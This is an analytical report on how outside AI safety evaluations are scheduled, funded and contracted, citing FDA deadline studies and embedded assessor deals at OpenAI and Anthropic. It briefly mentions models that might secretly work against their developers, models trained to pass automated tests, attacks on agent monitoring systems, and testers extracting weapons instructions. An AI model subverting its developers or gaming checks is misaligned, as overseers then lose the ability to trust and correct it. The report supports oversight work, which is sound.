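A 2008 paper by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline. FDA officials disputed the finding in a letter to the same journal that year. Carpenter and colleagues then produced new estimates from a longer sample, comparing drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Among the 337 drugs compared, those approved just before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the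 most serious kind of safety label, and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. Safety alerts were also more common for these drugs, but the difference in how often companies stopped selling some form of the drug was not statistically significant.

An odds ratio makes the difference look larger than it is. If 10% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 27% of drugs approved near the deadline received one, which is 2.7 times the rate. The figure for withdrawals is less certain, because regulators rarely withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

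Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with others that the FDA had approved before the law at the same point in the review, and got similar results. These checks make it less likely that difficult drugs explain the pattern, but they can't rule it out.

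Healio (2017) reports on a separate study, by Downing and colleagues, of drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Reviewers probably finish quickly when a drug is straightforward, so a short review isn't necessarily a bad one. The danger seems to come from having to finish a difficult review by a set date.

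The main evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used an internal FDA database. Drugs that had priority review or were approved with a boxed warning were more likely to have serious problems later. Most other easily measured facts from the review did not predict them. Schick and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been unable to see these problems in the data they had. If so, another month of review would not have prevented them.

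However, reviewers also decide on doses, warnings and instructions for doctors, and these decisions come last. Carpenter and colleagues found signs in the records of the FDA's advisory committees that deadlines cut this stage short. A reviewer who read the trial data correctly but had no time to agree on a clear warning could still leave patients at risk. The last stage of an AI evaluation is similar, because that is when people discuss what the findings mean and which safeguards the developer should add.

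Informal deadlines can have similar effects. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together approved almost 19% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but not the other way round. No regulator had an official target for those dates. Cohen and colleagues think officials wanted to finish pending work by then.

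Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The American estimate is only marginally significant under the strictest controls, but the European one is more robust. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. In years when December accounted for a larger share of approvals, the drugs approved that month also had more adverse effects on average.

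Cohen and colleagues propose capping each month's approvals at twice the recent average, or holding back drugs approved in a rush until someone reviews them again. Their data include the patients whom drugs injured but not those whom drugs helped, so they admit that rushed approvals might do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious.

These studies are a reason to avoid hard deadlines for AI evaluations, but the sizes of the effects don't carry over. The FDA reviews finished trials of a drug that stays the same, while an AI assessor has to build and run its own tests on a model that may change during the work. The FDA can also refuse approval, whereas an AI assessor usually has no power to delay a release. If the assessor hasn't finished by the deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

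### How long AI testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also described the tests as less thorough than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called the change reckless. When another publication asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

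That reply does not specify how many days the testers had. Automated tests could explain part of the cut in testing time, since software can finish in hours what once took people weeks, but they would not explain why the work became less thorough. The two periods may also measure different things, because six months could be the length of GPT-4's whole testing programme, while a few days could be the time one team was given.

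The other dated examples come from outside teams that worked inside a developer in 2026.

| Date | Work | People | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents | 1 | 3 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | Investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days on site |
| October 2026 | Attacking OpenAI's monitoring system | 2 | 3 weeks |

Averaging the periods in such a list would be a mistake. The two three-week engagements each examined a monitoring system, and neither team had to finish before a model's release. In November 2026 OpenAI announced further assessments, including one that will last four months, so the periods may be getting longer.

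The length of a testing period is also hard to interpret without knowing which version the team tested. OpenAI gave its assessors early versions of GPT-5, which let them start sooner. Two weeks with an early version and two days with the final one might appear in a report as more than two weeks of testing, even though the assessor had only two days to notice any changes in the final version.

The Hugging Face review shows how a short visit limits what a team can do. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three researchers at first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR's report of August 2026 describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, three people working eight hours a day would need about 49 days to read them all, and could read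 about 12% in six days. The researchers may also have worked away from the office.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the output of the AI agents that did much of the analysis often left out important details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. He also said there are no good methods yet for understanding what AI systems are doing when many work together. More days on site would have helped with the first problem, but the second needs new research.

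Even a rushed team can check some of the work it delegates. Suppose AI agents sort all 70,000 items and mark most of them harmless. A person could read 300 of the items marked harmless, chosen at random, in about five hours. If they found no mistakes, the rule of three implies that up to 1% of the items marked harmless, or almost 700, could still be wrongly sorted. That may not be good enough for an investigation that depends on a few crucial messages, but the report could at least state the limit.

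### Working back from the release decision

Developers often choose a launch date and give the assessor whatever time is left. It is better to start from the release decision and count backwards through everything that has to happen first. For the worked example, the schedule might look like this:

| Weeks before the decision | Work |
|---|---|
| 12 to 9 | Scope the evaluation, arrange access and build tasks, using an earlier version of the model |
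| 9 to 5 | Elicitation, main runs and reading, on a fixed version |
| 5 to 4 | Draft report and the developer's comments |
| 4 to 2 | Repairs and retests |
| 2 to 1 | Disagreements and the final report |
| 1 to 0 | Decision-makers read the report |

The original eight weeks ended with the report, so this schedule adds four. The whole team doesn't have to stay for all four extra weeks. Two people working on retests for two weeks would cost $30,000, and 300 more runs would cost $12,000. The example's contingency of $87,000 could cover both if nothing else had gone wrong.

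Only the first three weeks of work can happen before the developer has a version it intends to release. If the assessor receives that version two weeks before the decision and keeps one week for the final report and its readers, six people have 30 staff-days for elicitation, runs and reading, instead of the 110 in the plan. The assessor would have to cut most of the testing, even if it had built all its tasks in advance.

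#### Fixing the version

The developer and assessor should record exactly which model the assessor is testing, along with its instructions, filters and tools. The developer can keep working on a newer version, but it should release the version the assessor tested. If it wants to release the newer one, the assessor first needs a few days to rerun a sample of the tests. If the results differ noticeably, the work from week nine onwards may have to start again.

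The schedule should also count from the day the assessor completes its first successful run on the right version. If the assessor spends the first four working days of a four-week schedule waiting for accounts, it has only sixteen left for the evaluation.

#### Time for retests and disagreement

When an assessor finds a serious flaw, the developer needs time to repair it and the assessor needs time to check the repair. If the schedule doesn't include this time, the developer must either delay the launch or release an untested repair. The assessor should also repeat some of the tests that went well, because a repair can cause new problems elsewhere.

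Disagreements take time to resolve even when both sides are honest. The developer may say, for example, that the assessor used an unrealistic harness, and the assessor may need to rerun the test to check. The audit partners whom Lambert and colleagues surveyed had trouble resolving disagreements under shorter deadlines. If a week isn't enough, the final report can give both views, which is better than removing the finding because nobody had time to settle it.

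#### Letting findings move the date

The developer should decide in advance which events will postpone the decision. It will find this much harder once it has booked advertising and promised the model to customers. For the example, the rules could be:

- Each working day without access adds a day.
- A serious flaw postpones the decision until the assessor has tested the repair.
- A new version postpones it until the assessor has compared the two.
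- If a score is still rising steeply at the token limit, the assessor gets time for longer runs.

Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should apply these rules, and the assessor should be able to speak to that person directly. The experiment on early profit announcements suggests that an active board committee could fill this role well. The developer should avoid publicly announcing a launch date until it has seen the draft findings.

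A postponed decision needs a new date, or it may be delayed further. At the FDA, a standard drug's estimated approval rate fell by about three quarters in the month after the 12-month deadline. Some of the drugs still under review presumably needed more work, but others may have waited because nobody was in a hurry any more.

### Speed, minimum periods and continuous testing

Delay also harms people outside the company. Before the drug deadlines, patients sometimes waited years for treatments that worked. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. An AI model may help with medical research or find security holes before criminals do. If a new version repairs a flaw in the old one, people keep using the more dangerous model while they wait.

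The value of another week can be estimated in the same way as the value of another run. Suppose a developer thought there was a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and eight weeks of testing that had a 62% chance of finding it have found nothing. The chance that the flaw exists has fallen to about 4%. If six people spend one more week on elicitation and reading, with the same 1% chance per staff-day, they have a 26% chance of finding it if it is there. With a $20 million loss, the extra week is worth

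0.04 × 0.26 × $20 million ≈ $210,000

Subtracting $45,000 for staff leaves about $165,000, so the developer should wait only if the delay costs it less than that. If the loss were $200 million, it should wait if the delay costs up to about $2 million. A week's delay to a popular model could easily cost more than either amount. But for a flaw that could cause $20 billion of damage, the week would be worth around $200 million, most of it to people other than the developer. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to stop too early.

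Competition makes this worse. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public gains little if those customers move to a less thoroughly tested model. A legal minimum testing period would remove this disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. It would also let assessors refuse an impossible schedule without fearing that a rival would accept it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes provisions on evaluators' time.

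A fixed minimum has weaknesses too. Developers may treat it as the normal period, as Korean auditors did with recommended hours. It could be far too long for a small update and too short for a model with a new kind of ability. If a developer updates its model every month, a nine-week minimum for each version would leave two newer versions ready before it could release the first. Developers might respond by labeling major changes as minor.

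Continuous testing avoids some of these problems. Brundage and colleagues propose regular deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as how its public model behaves. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and would lapse once they were no longer met.

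Giving an assessor permanent access would spread the work more evenly over the year. The assessor would already have accounts, security approval and tasks when a new model arrived. In the worked example, it could skip most of the first three weeks' preparation and spend that time on the model. It would also see the developer's earlier models, so a sudden change in behaviour would stand out.

But with continuous testing, somebody has to pay for the assessor's staff all year, and a team that works with one developer for years may grow too close to it. Automatic tests mostly find the problems their builders expected, and the developer may gradually train its models to pass them. Continuous testing also doesn't remove the deadline, because the developer still has to decide on a particular day whether to release a particular version.

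The two approaches work better together. Developers could release small updates after an automatic comparison with the last version an assessor fully tested, if the results stayed within agreed limits. A model that had new abilities or failed the comparison would get a minimum testing period, counted from the day the assessor had working access to the final version. For the example evaluation, that would be about nine weeks, or less if the assessor already knew the developer's systems.

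A developer with an urgent reason to release sooner could adapt Cohen and colleagues' idea of holding back rushed decisions. It could give the model to a small group of customers first, let the assessor finish, and expand access only after a second review. This would let some people benefit from the model early while limiting the harm from a missed flaw. It works only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download.

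## Writing the contract

An assessor with enough money and time can still find little if its contract lets the developer withhold records or replace the model halfway through. Findings won't help outsiders if the developer can block their publication. The table gives a weak and a strong form of each main term, judged by how much they help the assessor find and report problems. The last two columns give the cost of the strong form.

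| Term | Weak form | Strong form | Cost to the developer | Cost to the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only the developer can add a question | The assessor can follow unexpected leads for a set number of days | Requests it hasn't planned for | Fewer days for the original questions |
| Access | Models, records and staff that the developer selects | Whatever an employee doing similar work could use, with listed exceptions | Staff time and a higher risk of leaks | Stricter security and more to read |
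| Computing | A sum of money in credits | A number of runs at a guaranteed speed | Computing it could have used itself | Has to forecast its needs |
| Payment schedule | After the developer accepts the report | In stages, as the assessor delivers the work | Pays before it knows how good the report is | Has to document its progress |
| Publication | Only with the developer's approval | After a short check for confidential details | May face bad publicity | Bears the blame for any errors |
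| Model version | The developer can change it at any time | One fixed version, with paid retests of later ones | Has to keep an old version running | Has to keep staff free for retests |
| Termination | The developer can stop at any time and pay only for finished work | Only for listed reasons, with payment for work done | Can't easily stop a project that is going badly | Can't easily leave one either |
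| Renewal | The developer decides after reading the report | Both sides agree on it beforehand | May have to keep a poor assessor | Has to commit staff early |

A short test of a public model doesn't need the strong form of every term. An assessor measuring how well a model writes software, for example, has little reason to interview the developer's staff.

### Scope, access and computing

The scope clause should specify the claim the assessor will test and who can expand the scope. If only the developer can, an assessor that notices something odd outside the scope needs the developer's permission to investigate it. The buyer can avoid this by reserving part of the budget for unexpected leads. In the worked example, reserving 20% of the 240 staff-days would set aside 48 days, worth $72,000. If nothing unexpected turns up, the assessor can spend those days on the original questions.

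Wider access can lead to firmer conclusions. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), broad analysis and deep access let METR put a limit on the risk from misaligned AI agents without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

The assessor then has to protect what it learns. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that METR keeps separate even within the organisation. Developers have good reason to ask for such measures. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

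Access also has to arrive on time. Each day that the six people in the example wait for access costs $9,000, so the contract should specify who pays for the delay.

Credits set in dollars may buy fewer runs than the assessor expected. If the developer replaces the model with one that costs twice as much per run, the $120,000 for model runs pays for 1,500 runs instead of 3,000. A daily limit on runs can also delay the work. The example's schedule allows about 20 working days for the main runs, or 150 runs a day. If the developer limits the assessor to 50 a day, the runs will take 12 weeks instead of four.

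Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some of their tests private, because a test loses much of its value once a developer can prepare for it. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", which means it doesn't store their inputs or the model's outputs. This leaves the developer with fewer records to examine if it later suspects a leak.

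### OpenAI's published clauses

The wording of such contracts is rarely public, but OpenAI published excerpts in November 2025. Under their terms, an assessor may use its results for research, education or academic publication as long as the use isn't commercial, it doesn't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

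The definition of confidential information is broad, covering any version of a model that the public can't use by the planned publication date, everything that version produces, and anything the assessor discovers by using it. Suppose an assessor spends six weeks on early versions and two on the version that OpenAI releases. Its results from the first six weeks stay confidential even after the release, because the public never got access to those versions. This could easily happen, since Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records OpenAI's statement that assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and final candidates for release.

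The ban on commercial use would also stop an assessor from selling its findings to insurers or business customers. In some of these contracts, OpenAI apparently owns the assessor's work and licenses it back. If that work includes the tasks the assessor built, the assessor may not be able to reuse them in a paid evaluation of another company's model. In the worked example, reusing tasks and human baselines saved $172,000 per engagement.

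One excerpt, which seems to come from a different type of agreement, has less restrictive terms. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work on publicly available versions without written approval. Two years is still a long time, because several newer models will probably have replaced the one in the report by then.

The same excerpt allows an assessor to disclose what a law or court requires, as long as it tries to limit the disclosure and lets the other party take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts provides for a voluntary warning. An assessor might therefore break its contract by telling a government about an urgent danger that it had no legal duty to report.

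OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists work by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it has approved. An accuracy check is useful because outsiders can easily misunderstand a developer's systems. But the published clauses don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds or set a deadline for its answer. A developer with that power could delay an unwelcome report until interest in it has faded, without refusing permission.

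The strong form gives the developer a fixed time to correct errors and mark confidential details, and then the assessor decides what to publish. SecureBio follows part of this procedure by sending developers its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information. Its reports also state how long it had access to the model and, if its resources were insufficient, how this probably affected its judgement.

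Apollo suggests that an outside assessor could review sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. That's better than publishing nothing, but readers then have to trust the assessor completely. They can judge the conclusion a little better if the assessor says what kind of evidence supports it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its view.

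Standard terms would save small assessors from negotiating all this alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has not issued any. In its report on third-party assessments, it describes what its members do or have considered, and acknowledges that no prescribed standards exist yet. METR refers to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A shared standard like this helps an assessor refuse a bad clause only if other assessors refuse it too.

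### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The four have quite different terms, according to the parties' statements quoted on the AI blog thezvi.

Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will examine four claims:

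- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it looks bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims.

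OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. This is better for readers than giving OpenAI a right to approve the whole report, because they should at least learn that something is missing.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined. Interviews are most valuable when they reveal something the company never wrote down, but such facts are also the hardest to prove independently.

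METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. METR can query versions of the model saved during training and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but haven't settled its scope.

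Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. It can use selected models, test results and safety documents, and speak to some researchers. It can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results influence decisions to release a model.

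Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they work, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This is closer to consulting than to an outside check, so it shouldn't count as independent assurance.

The published summaries don't list fees. METR charges no fees for its risk assessments, and OpenAI has agreed to supply Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing they need. Other financial ties also matter. The Information, as quoted by thezvi, reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Apollo became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in January 2026 and, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, offers a tool for monitoring AI agents. Large AI companies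 might buy this tool, so Apollo's reports should disclose any sales to OpenAI.

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This requirement will probably discourage the employees who most want to speak privately. The blog thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

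OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects the work to deepen. It also says that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that their access includes some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use.

The reply is partly fair, and a company may reasonably want to start small, but the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the terms are narrower than the promise. In October METR had proposed access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, as Mother Jones reports, and by then Anthropic had agreed to something close to it. A good test of OpenAI's intentions will be whether Transluce gets its second assessment with the broader access the two have discussed.

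### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe the terms. The comparison with Apollo is useful because both teams have six people.

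| Term | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Records and systems | Agreed claims, models and periods | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use |
| Conversations | With employees whom OpenAI selects | Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues |
| What the developer can withhold | Material it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
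| Redactions | Confidential information, including evidence | Narrow categories that both sides know in advance |
| Answer to redactions | Can explain their effect on the conclusions | Can publicly dispute them without revealing the content |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for its competitors. However, it generally tries to share details that are important enough to the assessment. METR keeps the assessment team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but also means that fewer colleagues can check the team's work.

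These terms came out of a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, partly to protect trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is in the top tier and has stronger rights than the others. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

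Even strong contract terms don't help if the auditors don't have time to use them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his concern. Six people working 220 days a year provide 1,320 staff-days, enough for five or six evaluations like the worked example. The team will have to leave most of Anthropic's work unexamined, so it matters a great deal who chooses what it examines.

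### How the form of payment affects the work

An assessor on a fixed fee gains by stopping early. Suppose the assessor in the worked example skips 20 of its 95 days of elicitation and reading. It keeps $30,000, and its chance of finding the subtle flaw described earlier falls from 62% to 53%. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists and missing it would cost $20 million, the buyer loses about $170,000 on average. The buyer may not notice, because the report will look much the same.

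An hourly or daily rate gives the assessor a reason to keep testing for too long. An assessor that charges $1,700 for a day that costs it $1,500 makes a $200 profit on each extra day, even when another day of testing is unlikely to reveal anything. A cap limits the bill, but once the assessor reaches it, further work is unpaid and the assessor has the same reason to stop as under a fixed fee.

Paying assessors per finding works well in public contests to break safeguards, where there may be many flaws and the organiser can check each one. It works badly for a rare and serious flaw. If there is a 10% chance that the flaw exists and a 62% chance that the assessor finds it if it does, the assessor would be paid about 6% of the time and would need almost $11 million per finding to cover its costs of $667,000. Smaller rewards for smaller flaws would provide steadier income, but the assessor would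 then look for easy flaws or report one flaw as several. It would also earn nothing for careful work that found no problem. OpenAI's policy that payment never depends on results seems to rule out paying its assessors per finding.

Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for accurate readings, not for the number of violations they found. That avoids the worst of these effects, but someone has to repeat part of the work to measure accuracy.

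An assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to please whoever will decide on it. This can affect even assessors that take no fee, because the reward may be access. Transluce could get broader access in its second assessment, and Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. A developer can sensibly check how an assessor handles secrets before sharing more of them. But it should base the decision on things like security and punctuality, which it can judge without considering whether it liked the report.

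A reasonable compromise is for the buyer to pay for an agreed number of staff-days and the assessor to refund any it doesn't use. The assessor then gains nothing by stopping early and can't extend the work without permission. It could still claim days that nobody worked, so the buyer needs time records and should occasionally check them.

Payment terms also matter. If the buyer pays everything 60 days after the final report, the assessor has to find up to $580,000 in the meantime, which a small non-profit may not have. If the last 10% depends on the developer accepting the report, the developer can delay the final $58,000 to bargain over the report's wording. The contract can instead list what the report must contain and make the payment due when the assessor delivers the report.

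### Version changes and termination

In the worked example, a new version of the model added $175,000 to the cost of the evaluation. If the contract doesn't cover such changes, the assessor has to absorb the extra cost or do less work. The contract should therefore say which changes require more testing and who pays for it. UK AISI has suggested testing again after a major update to the model, or when the system gains features such as web search or the ability to handle longer texts.

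A contract for a capability test can specify one fixed version of the model, but an embedded assessment has to cover versions from different stages of training. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The contract for an embedded assessment should let the assessor publish conclusions about the versions it covers, even if the developer never releases them.

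An assessor also needs the right to give no conclusion. Apollo Research declined to provide a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If an assessor loses part of its fee by declining, it may write a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

Cancellation can be expensive for the assessor even when the buyer pays for finished work. If the example's six people have no other work for two weeks after a sudden cancellation, they cost the assessor $90,000. A notice period would cover this, and a right to publish what the assessor had already found would make it harder for a developer to suppress results by cancelling the evaluation.

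### A model set of clauses

The clauses below use the worked example's budget and assume that the buyer, the developer and the assessor all sign, though the buyer and the developer may be the same company. An assessor with little bargaining power should probably insist first on the right to publish and to disclose any refusals of access, because readers can then allow for weaknesses in the other terms.

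1. The assessor will test the claim stated in the annex, on the version of the model named there. It may spend up to 48 of its 240 staff-days on other safety problems it discovers.
2. The developer will give the assessor the access that an employee doing similar work would have, apart from exceptions listed in the annex. It will explain any other refusal in writing, and the assessor may publish the fact that it refused.
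3. The assessor may speak privately to any employee who agrees to talk. The developer will not punish anyone for speaking to the assessor.
4. The developer will supply computing for 3,000 runs, at a speed of at least 150 a day. It will not store the assessor's private tests or use them for training.
5. The assessor will keep the developer's information secure, and will tell the developer promptly if it suspects a leak.
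6. The buyer will pay $580,000 in four instalments as the assessor delivers the work. The assessor will refund unused staff-days at $1,500 each. A person who is not responsible for the launch may approve up to $87,000 of extra work.
7. No payment depends on what the assessor finds. The assessor will own the tasks and tools it builds and may use them again.
8. The developer will have ten working days to correct errors in the draft and mark information in the confidential categories listed in the annex. The assessor will then publish its report. It will show where it removed something, and may say publicly that it disagrees with the removal.
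9. If the two sides disagree about whether information is confidential, an independent person whom they named at the start will decide within five working days.
10. The assessor may warn the government body named in the annex about a serious and urgent danger without asking the developer first.
11. If the developer changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its tools, it will tell the assessor before the change and keep the old version available until the assessor has published its report. The buyer will pay for any tests the assessor has to repeat.
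12. If the developer is late in providing access, the deadline will move by the same number of working days and the buyer will pay for the staff who had to wait.
13. Any party may end the contract if another seriously breaks it. Unless the assessor was at fault, the buyer will pay for the work done and two more weeks of staff time. The assessor may publish its findings so far under the same rules as a final report.
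14. The assessor may decline to give a conclusion if the evidence is too weak. It will explain why and receive its full payment for the work.
15. The assessor and the staff on the project will own no shares in the developer. The assessor will sell the developer no other services during the project or for a year afterwards.
16. The buyer will decide whether to commission another evaluation before it sees the draft report.

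## Public budgets and audits required by law

A government that wants AI models examined can employ its own testers, hire contractors, or require developers to buy audits from private firms. Taxpayers pay for the first two, and the government decides what to test. Requiring developers to buy audits costs taxpayers much less, but the developer then usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Government testers

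Britain has gone furthest in employing its own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of £66 million a year, according to an account from January 2026. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a lower total of roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

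According to The Star, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Its staff got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The institute has enough resources to get past current models' safeguards. It is less clear whether it has enough to conclude that a model is safe, because that takes far more work than finding one gap. The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies on emerging threats, an advantage that a private assessor can't easily buy.

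The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That figure is old, and the government has since expanded its plans. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the new state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

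The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, because the office regulates AI as well as testing it. It is buying much of its testing capacity from contractors through the €9 million tender described earlier.

### What a budget could buy

At $1.30 to the pound, £66 million is about $86 million. If the British institute spent all of it on one kind of work, it could pay for the following each year:

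| Engagement | Assumed cost | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example | $667,000 | 128 |
| A level 2 audit | $1 million | 86 |
| A level 3 audit | $3 million | 28 |

By the same arithmetic, $10 million would pay for 15 evaluations like the worked example.

These numbers are much too high, mainly because the institute would run out of staff time before it ran out of money. A hundred technical staff working 220 days a year provide 22,000 staff-days, enough for 91 evaluations of 240 staff-days each. But they also do research, build new tests and advise ministers. If they spend half their time on evaluations, they can complete only 45.

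Even the figure of 45 holds only if anyone can do any job and the work arrives evenly through the year. Fifty people make eight teams of six. If the institute divides them equally between biology, hacking, loss of control and safeguards, it has two teams for each. When three developers release models within the same eight weeks, in each area either one developer's model goes untested or the teams do less on each model. Extra money would help only slowly, because the institute pays less than the AI companies that compete for the same people.

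### What each rule requires

The table compares the main rules in Europe and the United States. None of the American rules sets a minimum number of hours or days.

| Rule | Status | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Minimum effort, time or competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer, in practice | Developer | Qualified staff, adequate computing, and 20 business days as a guide |
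| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | "Demonstrated competence" |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but no duty to buy an audit | Whoever wants the audit | Whoever wants the audit | State criteria for expertise, due by 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from 2027, with no audit duty | Developer, if it hires anyone | Developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations | Set through the licence |
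| White House accord | Voluntary | Not settled | Developer | None reported |

#### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. According to NPR, using outside evaluators is recommended under the Act but not required. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

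The code is more specific about resources than any of the American laws. Evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and the code gives examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years of experience in the field. Developers should give the teams enough staff, engineering support and time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

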